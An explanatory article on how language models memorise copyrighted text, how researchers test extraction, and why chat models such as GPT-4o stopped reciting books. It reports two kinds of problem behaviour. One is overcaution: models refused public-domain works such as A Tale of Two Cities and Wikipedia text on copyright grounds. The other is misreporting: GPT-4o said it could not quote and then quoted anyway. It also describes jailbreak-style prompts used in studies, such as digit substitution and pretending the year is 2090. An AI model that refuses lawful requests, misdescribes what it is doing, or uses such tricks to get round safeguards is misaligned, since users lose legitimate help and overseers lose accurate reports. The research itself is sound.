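# Why newer chat models will not quote copyrighted text, and what that does to tests of memorisation

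## What does it mean for a model to have memorised a text, and how is that tested?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on enormous collections of writing, much of it copyrighted, including novels, song lyrics and newspaper articles. A model mostly learns general things from this material, such as grammar, facts and style, but it can also reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Early chat models often recited such passages when users asked for them. Later ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, usually decline or offer a summary. This change matters to researchers and courts as well as users, because the usual way to test whether a model has memorised a text is to try to get the model to reproduce it.

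### From tokens to a chat model

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at about 75 words.

The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, in which "time" will probably be the most likely token after "once upon a". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, the same prompt (the text a user puts in) always produces the same output. It can also draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities,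 in which case the output can differ from one try to the next.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, often billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Training adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. The finished model has no separate files of its training text, so whatever it keeps of that text is in the weights.

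This first stage of training produces a base model, which can only continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers turn the base model into a chat model by training it further, on instructions paired with good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, until it answers users and follows rules. This further training adjusts the base model's existing weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, and calculate the exact probability it gives to any passage. With a closed model, outsiders usually see only the text it produces.

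### What the model holds and what it puts out

A model has memorised a piece of training text when its weights hold that text in some form. For Cooper and Grimmelmann, this means someone could rebuild an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that text from the model, so knowing the plot does not count. In *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models*, Karamolegkou, Li and colleagues (2023) make the same point about people, who can remember what *Pride and Prejudice* is about without having memorised it.

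Extraction is the reproduction of memorised text in a model's output, either verbatim or near-verbatim (with small differences). Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its output. Extraction therefore requires memorisation, but a model can memorise a passage without reproducing it.

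A model has memorised a text, in the sense used here, if it gives the text a far higher probability than it would give comparable writing it has never seen. That probability can still be so small that the model never produces the text in practice. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap for Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight base model. The paper computes the probability of each 50-token stretch of the novel, given the 50 tokens before it. It does the same for a newer book by Brown, published too late for the model to have trained on it, and takes the highest probability reached by any of that book's own prose as the threshold for memorisation. Stretches above this threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the novel would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. The least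 likely memorised stretches had probabilities around 10⁻²¹. A tester sending a thousand prompts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95% sure of seeing such a stretch once.

### The continuation probe and the direct request

A probe is a prompt meant to reveal whether a model has memorised a given text. Researchers most often use a continuation probe, which supplies the start of a passage and checks whether the model produces the rest. In the standard version, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, prompts the model with the first 50 and compares its output with the other 50. Only an exact match counts. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave an early formal definition. A passage *s* is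 extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a *k*-token string *p* directly followed by *s*, and the model outputs *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) also ran the probe on a smaller scale, using a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, which is now in the public domain in the United States. They prompted Meta's first Llama models with 25 tokens about Tom and Daisy Buchanan, ending "they smashed up things and creatures and then". To pass, a model had to reproduce the remaining 32 tokens of the sentence exactly, starting with "retreated back into their money or their vast carelessness". The 30-billion-weight version did so with a probability of 35.2%, or about once in every three tries. This is good evidence that the model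 has memorised the sentence, but not evidence of where it got it, since blogs and essays widely quote the line.

The result also depends on how much text the tester supplies. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a 6-billion-weight model reproduced 33% of the test passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. The weights were the same in both cases, but the longer prompt elicited passages that the shorter one did not.

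Continuation probes suit base models, which only continue text. A chat model given half a paragraph may instead comment on it or ask what the user wants, so testers of chat models have often named a work and asked for its text directly. Karamolegkou and colleagues used continuation probes for the open models and questions such as "What is the first page of [TITLE]?" for GPT-3.5 and Claude. The prompts collected in *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) range from a polite request for the first paragraph to a demand for the whole first chapter, and in one the user claims to have forgotten how the book ends. A few combine the two methods by supplying a sentence and asking for the ten that follow.

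Karamolegkou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the first line of *The Adventures of Pinocchio*, which is also out of copyright. It answered, "Once upon a time there was a piece of wood." The English text they checked against opens with "Centuries ago there lived", then its young readers guess that a king is coming, and only after that does the piece of wood appear. A marker could fail this answer because it isn't the first line, or give it credit because its words appear a few sentences later. A continuation probe avoids this ambiguity because the prompt fixes exactly which words should follow.

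### Why fifty tokens

Even if we mark GPT-3.5's answer generously, it is only ten words long, and its first four words are the most common opening in storytelling. Any model trained on fairy tales could produce them without having memorised *Pinocchio*. Many short matches are stock phrases like this one or coincidences.

An exact copy of a text can also come from the prompt. If a user asks a chat model to repeat a sentence given in the prompt, a perfect copy shows only that the model follows instructions. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran this deliberately flawed test on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model, with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen. It repeated both sets equally well. Less obvious versions of this mistake occur in serious work, for instance when a prompt contains a detailed summary of the passage the tester hopes to extract.

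Length is the main protection against mistaking a chance match for memorisation. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If every token has the same probability *q*, below 1, a passage of *n* tokens has probability *qⁿ*, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows.

| Length of passage | If each token has a 50% chance | If each token has a 90% chance |
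|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 3% | 59% |
| 10 tokens | 0.1% | 35% |
| 50 tokens | 1 in about 10¹⁵ | 0.5% |
| 100 tokens | 1 in about 10³⁰ | 0.003% |

Even 50% is a high estimate for ordinary prose, where many words could come next at most points in a sentence. The right-hand column describes text so predictable that the model is nearly certain at every step, yet a 50-token match still occurs only about once in 200 tries. For the *Gatsby* sentence, a 35.2% chance of getting 32 tokens in a row right means an average probability of about 97% per token. General skill at English doesn't make a model that certain of Fitzgerald's choice of words.

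Requiring a longer match reduces false positives in tests of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a base model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries written after it was collected. The second set was a negative control, since the model could not have seen those passages and any success on them was a false positive. When the model had to produce only the next ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extraction could be explained without memorisation. At 50 tokens, the success rate on training passages fell to 0.74%, and the false-positive rate was close to zero.

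The usual minimum for claiming extraction is now 50 tokens, or about 37 words of ordinary English. Carlini and colleagues were already using this minimum in 2022, though 50 tokens came to only 25 words in their data, which included computer code. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) supported the figure by looking for accidental overlap between newly written news articles and an older training dataset. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

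Some studies still count much shorter runs, and their totals can be badly misleading. Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study of copyrighted books that added up matches of as few as five words. For 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported that the model had memorised between 20% and 51% of the book, although no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. Some of the five-word matches may well reflect memorisation, but there is no way to tell how many without a negative control.

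Even a long match doesn't prove memorisation, because some long passages are easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, passages from a dataset it had not trained on, and it correctly produced the next 50 tokens for about 6% of them. These were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A similarly sized model that had trained on the dataset completed 40%. The Stanford AI Lab describes a subtler case, in which a model called Pythia 6.9B correctly continued a list of medical abbreviations that appeared only once in its training data. An earlier version of the model, saved before training had reached that list, produced the same continuation, so the match was not evidence that the model had memorised the list after seeing it once. This is a small worry for a page of a novel but a real one for tables, legal boilerplate and licence notices, where a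 careful tester runs a control, such as a model that has not trained on the text.

### What every probe takes for granted

Carlini and colleagues found that models are more likely to reproduce passages that recur more often in their training data. This fits with Karamolegkou and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 reproduced more text from books with more reviews and editions. Within one family of models, a tenfold increase in size also raised the share of test passages extracted by 19 percentage points.

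With these precautions, a long match is strong evidence of memorisation, but a missing match is much harder to interpret. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues warn against treating it as a sign that the model never trained on the text, or even that it did not memorise it, since another method might have extracted the passage. In their tests, Llama models produced no distinctive text from many books that Meta had certainly trained them on.

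For a base model, a failed continuation probe gives some evidence about the weights, because all the model does is predict the next token. A chat model's reply also depends on its later training and any safeguards its developer has added. When Nasr and colleagues first ran their usual extraction tests on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, it appeared to have memorised almost nothing. They suspected that this was because it had been trained as a chat assistant. Such a result is evidence that a model hasn't memorised a text only if we assume that it would recite the text if it could.

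## Why did earlier chat models recite text on request, and when did they stop?

Early chat models recited text on request because they had memorised it and their training rewarded them for doing what users asked. OpenAI's models mostly stopped reciting copyrighted books in the second half of 2023, and by mid-2024 GPT-4o refused nearly every direct request to recite one. Other developers made this change at different times, and some popular chat models of 2024 still rarely refused.

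### Why asking was enough

A model can recite only text it has memorised in its weights, which can include much of a popular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B by supplying the novel's first few words.

Ordinary chat training doesn't teach a model to withhold copyrighted text. Developers reward the answers that people find most useful, and someone who asks for the first page of a novel will usually prefer the page to a refusal. Unless the developer also trains the model to decline, reciting the page is simply following instructions.

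Two early open-weight chat models, Alpaca and Vicuna, give an idea of what happens without that extra training. Their makers started from Meta's first Llama models, whose training data included Books3, a collection of 196,640 books gathered from file-sharing services. They then trained Alpaca to imitate an older OpenAI model, and Vicuna on chatbot conversations that users had shared. *LLMs and Memorization*, by Felix Mueller and colleagues, tested both on requests for passages from copyrighted books. Neither model refused any of the requests in a sample of at least 260 replies from each. Vicuna gave a long passage from the book in 8.3% of its replies, and most of its other replies were invented quotations.

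OpenAI's safeguards could work much better for one kind of text than for another. In *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for the lyrics of the 100 most-streamed songs on Spotify and for the first 100 words of 50 copyrighted bestsellers. The model refused 95% of the requests for lyrics but only 18% of the requests for book text.

### Reciting bestsellers in 2023

Karamolegkou and colleagues showed in October 2023 that getting a passage took little effort. They tested 19 bestsellers published since the 1930s and 1,826 exercises from LeetCode, a programming site whose terms forbid copying. In one sample prompt, the user claims to have forgotten the first page of *Gone with the Wind* and asks for a reminder. The reply begins with the novel's real opening.

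For each book, they kept the best of five attempts and counted the words that the reply and the book had in common, in the same order. They compared this count with a limit of 50 words, a rule of thumb in publishing for quotations from magazines and teaching material. GPT-3.5 exceeded 50 words for ten of the 19 books, and Claude for seven. The longest matches were 161 words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from GPT-3.5 and 159 words of *Lolita* from Claude. The models also reproduced more than 50 words from each of about 600 LeetCode exercises.

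The count allows gaps between matching words, so the lowest scores, around a dozen words, are weak evidence of memorisation. The highest scores are far too high to be due to chance.

In one failure, GPT-3.5 was asked to print out *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* and gave the real first sentence, then made up the rest. Its best attempt at the same book contained 115 matching words, so the invented version did not show that the model lacked the text. Karamolegkou and colleagues concluded that their figures were probably too low.

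By August 2023, ChatGPT had begun to break off when users tried to extract the next sentence of a text, according to *Trustworthy LLMs*, a survey from the Chinese technology company ByteDance (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023). IT World Canada reported that earlier versions had not done this, and that the researchers suspected OpenAI had added a mechanism to detect such attempts. ChatGPT still reproduced some copyrighted text.

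### How Mueller and colleagues measured the change

To find out when a model stopped reciting text, a tester needs to try the same requests on several dated versions of it. Mueller and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as part of a comparison of seven chat models.

They chose 20 copyrighted books, including *The Hobbit*, *Lolita* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and 20 public-domain books, including *Moby-Dick*, *Dracula* and *Pride and Prejudice*. They sorted the books by European law, under which copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death. All 40 are famous enough that a model has probably trained on them.

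The team wrote 29 prompt templates and filled them in for each book, which made 1,147 prompts. Most are requests a student might make, such as for a long quotation of a sad scene or of the passage that introduces a character. Eight templates are designed to get round a safeguard. One of these is a request for the opening with every "a" replaced by 4 and every "o" by 0, and another has the model pretend the year is 2090, when many of the copyrights will have expired. Every prompt is a request for as much text as possible, and a longer quotation is more helpful to the user but more likely to infringe copyright.

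A program then searched each reply for passages from the book. It let single words differ as long as the two words before each difference matched, so that a British spelling or a change between editions would not hide a copied passage. Across all the models, this near-verbatim matching found 31,747 long matches, compared with 20,811 for exact matching. The team checked the most doubtful matches by hand, and all were real reproductions. Allowing two different words in a row produced false matches.

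The program counted only matches longer than 160 characters, or roughly 40 tokens. Mueller and colleagues took this threshold from a German law on online platforms, which presumes, under certain conditions, that users may lawfully post extracts of up to 160 characters. The law does not cover language models, so the threshold is only an analogy. It is slightly looser than the usual 50-token minimum for memorisation, but still much longer than the accidental overlaps that Nasr and colleagues found.

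The study's main measure is the significant reproduction rate (SRR), the average number of characters that a model reproduces per book:

SRR = total characters in all long matches ÷ number of books

The total covers the replies to all the prompts about a book, so a rate of 3,000 means about 100 characters per prompt. A passage can count more than once if different prompts elicit different parts of it.

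A low rate on copyrighted books could mean that a model withholds them, or only that it is bad at reciting. To tell these apart, the study also calculates a copyright discrimination ratio (CDR):

CDR = SRR on copyrighted books ÷ SRR on public-domain books

The ratio would be 1 for a model that recited both kinds of book equally and 0 for a model that recited only public-domain books.

The ratio alone can mislead. Alpaca never refused, yet its ratio was 0.022, almost the same as the 0.023 of the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Alpaca recited very little, only 4 characters per copyrighted book and 159 per public-domain book. Passages from public-domain classics are probably also more common in training data, which would lower the ratio even for a model with no safeguards. Comparing versions of the same model is more informative, especially when both rates are given.

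### What changed between June and November 2023

The figures below are the average number of characters reproduced per book, with the ratio between them.

| Model | Version | Copyrighted books | Public-domain books | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 2,413 | 27,589 | 0.087 |
| GPT-3.5 | June 2023 | 2,895 | 25,390 | 0.114 |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2023 | 62 | 2,716 | 0.023 |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 3,324 | 23,199 | 0.143 |
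| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 775 | 33,034 | 0.023 |

In June the two models behaved much alike. By November, GPT-4 was reproducing 77% less text from copyrighted books but 42% more from public-domain ones. If the new version had become worse at reciting, or had stopped giving long quotations of any kind, it would have reproduced less of both. The suppression was selective, so the model or its safeguards must have distinguished, at least roughly, between copyrighted and public-domain books.

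OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so another possibility is that the November version was trained on fewer copyrighted books. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because nearly three quarters of its replies about those books were refusals that mentioned copyright. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, the model line that began with the November version, and other models by putting copyrighted text into the prompt and asking them to repeat it. GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate was 30% to 50% higher than that of the other models. Repeating supplied text takes no memorisation, so gaps in the training data cannot explain these refusals.

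The update to GPT-3.5 was much less selective. The model's reproduction of copyrighted books fell by 98%, but its reproduction of public-domain books fell too, by 89%. Its ratio was nevertheless the same as GPT-4's, so anyone who looked only at the ratio would have thought the two updates equally selective, even though GPT-4 still reproduced twelve times as much public-domain text.

These differences are too large to be noise. Mueller and colleagues averaged only five runs for each older version, but they ran the test 30 times on the November GPT-4 and estimated that a single run would give between 546 and 1,357 characters per copyrighted book. The June figure is more than double the top of that range.

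The June versions already had some kind of safeguard. They often began a copyrighted passage and stopped after a few words, which Mueller and colleagues attributed to a filter. This fits what ByteDance's researchers had described that August. But the June version of GPT-3.5 reproduced slightly more copyrighted text than the March version, so these interruptions had not lowered the total. In the November versions, refusals had largely replaced the interruptions, which occurred only seven times in the whole evaluation.

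All of this happened before the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that the complaint included near-verbatim extracts from Times articles.

### What the models gave instead

Mueller and colleagues also sorted a sample of the replies by hand, at least 260 for each model and each set of books. The table shows the results for three of the seven models, including the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A long match is longer than 160 characters.

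| Reply | GPT-4, copyrighted | GPT-4, public domain | GPT-3.5, copyrighted | GPT-3.5, public domain | Llama 2, copyrighted | Llama 2, public domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal that cites copyright | 73.3% | 17.6% | 35.8% | 34.8% | 33.0% | 10.3% |
| Other refusal | 0.3% | 1.4% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Long match | 7.3% | 59.1% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Short match | 5.8% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 6.1% | 18.1% |
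| Invented quotation | 3.5% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 30.7% | 39.0% |
| Summary or other non-literal answer | 4.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Anything else | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

For copyrighted books, GPT-4 typically declined, citing copyright, and offered to summarise the book or discuss its themes. GPT-3.5's refusals were often more curt. When asked for the last chapter of *The Hobbit*, it replied, "Sorry, but I can't do that," and suggested a summary. The study counts this as an "other refusal" because it doesn't mention copyright, so many of the replies in that category may come from the same safeguard as the explicit copyright refusals.

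The table also understates how often the models gave summaries, because each reply has only one label and a refusal takes priority over a summary. When the team relabelled a smaller sample of replies from GPT-4 and Llama 2 and allowed several labels per reply, about 10.5% of the replies about copyrighted books combined a refusal with a summary or another non-literal answer.

In about 3% of cases, GPT-4 replied that it could not provide the text, then gave a long match anyway. When asked for the longest quotation it knew from *The Catcher in the Rye*, it replied that it couldn't give very long extracts, then produced 473 characters of Holden Caulfield's speech about the field of rye. In other cases, slightly disguising the request was enough to get the text. When a prompt asked for the beginning of *The Hobbit* as a poem, using only the original words with extra line breaks, GPT-4 supplied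 507 characters of the book.

Short matches were often well-known lines. GPT-4, for example, once quoted a single 68-character sentence from *Watership Down* and suggested that the user borrow or buy the book to read more.

The GPT models seldom invented quotations, but Llama 2 did so in 30.7% of its replies about copyrighted books. For the first paragraph of *Jonathan Livingston Seagull*, it invented a passage in which the young gull knows from the moment he hatches that he is different. It also mixed real and invented text without marking which was which. One reply began with the real opening of *Harry Potter*, departed from it, returned to the original for another 175 characters, and ended with a long invented scene in which a neighbour gives Harry a magic book. The study counts this reply as a long match because it ignores invented text in any reply that also contains real text.

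These invented quotations were more likely failed attempts to reproduce the real text than a copyright safeguard. Llama 2 invented quotations even more often for public-domain books, which can be quoted freely.

### Refusing books that anyone may copy

The same safeguards also blocked public-domain text. The November version of GPT-4 refused 19% of requests for public-domain books, nearly always on copyright grounds. Some of these replies included the book's correct publication date but still described the book as protected. GPT-3.5 refused 91%, though it mentioned copyright in only 35% of its replies. Llama 2 refused about 12%.

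A refusal rate on copyrighted books is hard to interpret without the matching rate for public-domain books. GPT-3.5 refused 96% of requests for copyrighted books, but it refused almost as many for public-domain ones, so the 96% figure alone is weak evidence of copyright compliance.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, had the same problem. In tests that combined direct requests with continuation probes, Liu, Sun and colleagues found that it refused 75% of the time for public-domain bestsellers and 81% for well-known public-domain poems. In one reply, Claude 3 declined to give the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities* on the grounds that this would copy protected material, although the novel was published in 1859. GPT-4o refused only 2% of the time for the bestsellers and 1.5% for the poems, and it reproduced long stretches of both.

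Mistaken copyright refusals still occurred in 2025. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat text from Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying. OpenAI's models occasionally declined and cited copyright policy.

### The same requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

*LLMs and Memorization* only covers versions available up to January 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Liu, Sun and colleagues extended the comparison in mid-2024 by giving identical prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Some prompts asked for the first 100 words of each book or the full lyrics of each song. Others supplied the first 50 words of a text, without instructions, to test whether the model would continue it. They then measured the longest unbroken run of words each reply shared with the original.

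| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo: refusals | GPT-4o: refusals | GPT-3.5 Turbo: average longest match | GPT-4o: average longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request, copyrighted bestsellers | 18% | 98% | 17.8 words | 2.0 words |
| Request, books copyrighted in some countries only | 5% | 80% | 45.5 words | 11.2 words |
| Request, song lyrics | 95% | 100% | 1.8 words | 1.7 words |
| Continuation, copyrighted bestsellers | 2% | 0% | 4.0 words | 8.7 words |
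| Continuation, books copyrighted in some countries only | 0% | 0% | 7.7 words | 37.8 words |
| Continuation, song lyrics | 1% | 17% | 8.2 words | 4.3 words |

The change is almost complete for direct requests. GPT-4o refused 98% of requests for text from copyrighted bestsellers, and its responses matched the books by an average of two words, no more than any two English texts would share. It also refused most requests for books that are under copyright in some countries but not in others, while GPT-3.5 Turbo usually tried to answer them.

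GPT-4o had stopped reciting books when users asked for them by name, but it could still continue some of them from their first 50 words. It refused none of these continuation probes for the bestsellers, and its average match was about twice as long as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The average was still short, but the longest match from a bestseller was 119 words, and one from the partly protected books reached 206.

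Liu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I apologize" or "Here is a summary of". Their rates therefore include some replies that gave a summary, and miss any refusal that used none of the phrases. But this method can't explain the gap between 18% and 98%, because the length of the matches changed too.

Their 18% for GPT-3.5 Turbo is harder to reconcile with the 96% that Mueller and colleagues found for its November 2023 version. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since one study asked for 100 words and the other for as much text as possible. The studies may also have tested different versions, because OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 Turbo for a series of models. Refusal rates from different studies therefore don't form a reliable timeline, and only comparisons that use the same prompts show how a model has changed.

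Other companies' models refused at very different rates when Liu and colleagues tested them. Claude 3 Haiku refused every direct request for a copyrighted bestseller, months after Karamolegkou and colleagues had reported an earlier Claude reciting *Lolita*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused none of the same requests, and Meta's Llama 3 refused 8%.

The language of a request may matter as well. In *The Smoking Gun*, a 2024 student paper, Budzik tested GPT-4 in Polish on 80 popular books and poems and reported no refusals. The model correctly produced 71 tokens of *Nic dwa razy*, a poem by Wisława Szymborska still under copyright. The prompt may also explain the lack of refusals, because it told GPT-4 that it was the work in question and had to complete quotations from itself.

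GPT-4o's refusals do not mean it learned less from books than its predecessor. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested whether models could recognise passages from paywalled programming books, without asking them to recite anything. GPT-4o scored 82%, where guessing would give 50%, and recognised these books much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

No study appears to have tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the chat models of 2025 and 2026 with the same set of requests, so anyone tracing the change beyond mid-2024 has to rely on separate tests with different prompts.

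## Why did companies make their models summarise instead of quote?

Copyright protects an author's words but not the ideas and facts behind them, so discussing a book usually carries much less legal risk for a model's maker than quoting it. OpenAI's public rules for its models have included respect for creators' rights since May 2024, and its example of a good refusal offers an analysis instead of the text. The large drop in recitation came earlier, in the second half of 2023, while lawsuits were mounting. OpenAI does not appear to have explained that drop, so its cause can only be inferred from the timing and the company's interests.

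### What copyright leaves free

Copyright protects the wording of a work but not its ideas, a rule lawyers call the idea/expression distinction. Anyone may write that a hobbit leaves home with thirteen dwarves to win back treasure from a dragon, but Tolkien's sentences about the journey belong to his estate. Copyright doesn't protect facts either, no matter who collected them. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a publisher had copied more than a thousand listings from another company's phone book. The US Supreme Court found no infringement, because names and numbers are facts and alphabetical order takes no originality.

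Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, apply the distinction to language models. Training is supposed to leave a model with abstract patterns rather than particular sentences. When a model memorises a passage, it hasn't abstracted enough, and its output is more likely to infringe. They also note that removing copyrighted works from the training data would remove the useful information in them. A model that trains on a book but only summarises it can still use the book's facts and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

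A summary can still infringe copyright. The law covers "substantially similar" copies as well as exact ones, and it protects more of a novel than its exact wording. In *Twin Peaks Productions v. Publications International* (1993), a US appeals court ruled against a guidebook that retold eight episodes of the television series in detail, with the plot twists in their original order. A one-paragraph description of the premise would almost certainly not have infringed.

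No word count separates a permitted summary from an infringing one. In 1930, Judge Learned Hand compared a play to a series of increasingly general summaries of itself and wrote of the point where protection ends, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." A chatbot that summarises a thriller scene by scene may cross that boundary without quoting a line. In October 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT outputs that included summaries of their novels.

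A short summary of a news article is less likely to infringe copyright than a quotation, because most of what it takes from the article is fact. The newspaper can still lose readers who read the summary instead of the article.

### The lawsuits of 2022 and 2023

In November 2022, programmers brought one of the first suits over generated text, *Doe v. GitHub*. They alleged that the coding tools Codex and Copilot reproduced their code verbatim without following its licences.

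Book authors followed in 2023. The novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI in June, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers in July, and a group that included the novelist Michael Chabon in September. They objected mainly to OpenAI's use of their books for training. The June and July complaints cited ChatGPT's summaries as evidence that it had been trained on the books, so switching from quotations to summaries would not have satisfied these authors. In October, music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that Claude reproduced their song lyrics.

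The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI on 27 December 2023. According to Freeman and colleagues, the complaint alleged infringement both when OpenAI copied articles for training and when its models reproduced them for users. Exhibit J of the complaint listed one hundred articles that the models had allegedly memorised, with near-verbatim excerpts from the models' output. The Times said it had given GPT-4 short pieces of its articles (a continuation probe) and received near-exact matches of about 2,000 characters. It argued that such output could reduce its web traffic and revenue.

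OpenAI replied publicly in January 2024. It called regurgitation, its word for reciting memorised text, a rare bug it was working to eliminate. It also accused the Times of manipulating prompts to make it happen.

Exhibit J was not a typical sample of Times articles. When Freeman and colleagues tested 99 articles from the exhibit with their simplest prompt, GPT-4's longest unbroken match averaged 65 characters, compared with 33 for other Times articles. This somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that long recitations were rare. The team could not reproduce the 2,000-character matches, but this is weak evidence against the Times, because OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime or the exhibit may have left out part of the prompt.

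Whether recitation is a bug could also matter in court. Freeman and colleagues suggest that it might affect whether the copying counts as fair use, which courts decide case by case by weighing four factors, and whether OpenAI is responsible for copying by its users. A company that trains its model to decline to quote can point to the refusals as evidence that it never meant the product to copy.

The Times complaint cannot have caused the fall in recitation between June and November 2023, because the Times filed it afterwards. The dispute behind the complaint might have contributed, since the newspaper had raised its concerns with OpenAI that April. The authors' suits fit the dates better, but OpenAI could have begun retraining its models before any author sued.

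### What the published rules require

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑4o System Card*, a safety report dated 8 August 2024, that it had trained the model "to refuse requests for copyrighted content, including audio, consistent with our broader practices". The last phrase implies that other OpenAI models had similar training. The company also adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations and built new ones to block music. In an early test version of ChatGPT's voice mode, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing at all.

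The card also explains why OpenAI does most of its safety work after the first stage of training. The company believes that filtering the training data alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. OpenAI was writing about harms in general, but quotation is a good example, because the same paragraph of a novel may be harmless in a review and infringing in a copied chapter.

This system card describes one model as it was released in 2024, so it doesn't set rules for the models of late 2026. OpenAI's standing rules are in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* shows that the first version, from May 2024, already included a rule called "Respect creators and their rights".

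The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) states this rule in one sentence. The model must respect the intellectual property of authors and artists but should still try to help the user. Two examples follow, one about song lyrics and one about a news article behind a paywall. The first version used the same two examples, and Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that they "seem importantly distinct". One difference is that a model may have memorised the lyrics but would have to fetch the article. The rule sets no word limit and gives no guidance on short quotations.

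OpenAI has since updated the 2025 edition. It revised the Spec on 18 August 2026, and its summary of that update in *Model Release Notes* lists no change to the copyright rule. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

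Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users was essentially the same, and the highest-level rules put more emphasis on preventing violations of the law. The creators' rule therefore probably survives in some form, though perhaps not with its 2025 wording or rank.

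How much of a poem a model may quote will probably remain a matter of judgement. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

Separate rules apply to users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, allow the company to withdraw access from anyone who circumvents its safeguards, which could include a researcher who tries to extract a book.

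Anthropic and Google have taken similar measures. Freeman and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models, like OpenAI's, used both refusal training and output filters against verbatim copying. Google also has a safeguard, and some developers have complained on its forum that Gemini returned no answer and gave "recitation" as the reason.

### A request for a song lyric

The October 2025 Spec gives the creators' rule root authority, the highest level, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can switch it off. For example, a company that builds a karaoke app on the model can't switch the rule off so that users can get the full lyrics of a recent hit.

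OpenAI's example covers only songs that are not in the public domain, so the model then has to judge whether the song is protected. If it is, the model should say that it can't provide the full lyrics and offer an analysis of the key themes. Beginning the reply with the first verse breaks the rule. In legal terms, the model withholds the song's expression and offers its ideas.

The same edition also covers the obvious follow-up requests:

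| What the user does next | What the model should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the lyrics are for a history project | Decline | The Spec makes no exception for informational or historical purposes |
| Pastes in the lyrics and asks for a translation | Translate them | The user already has the text |
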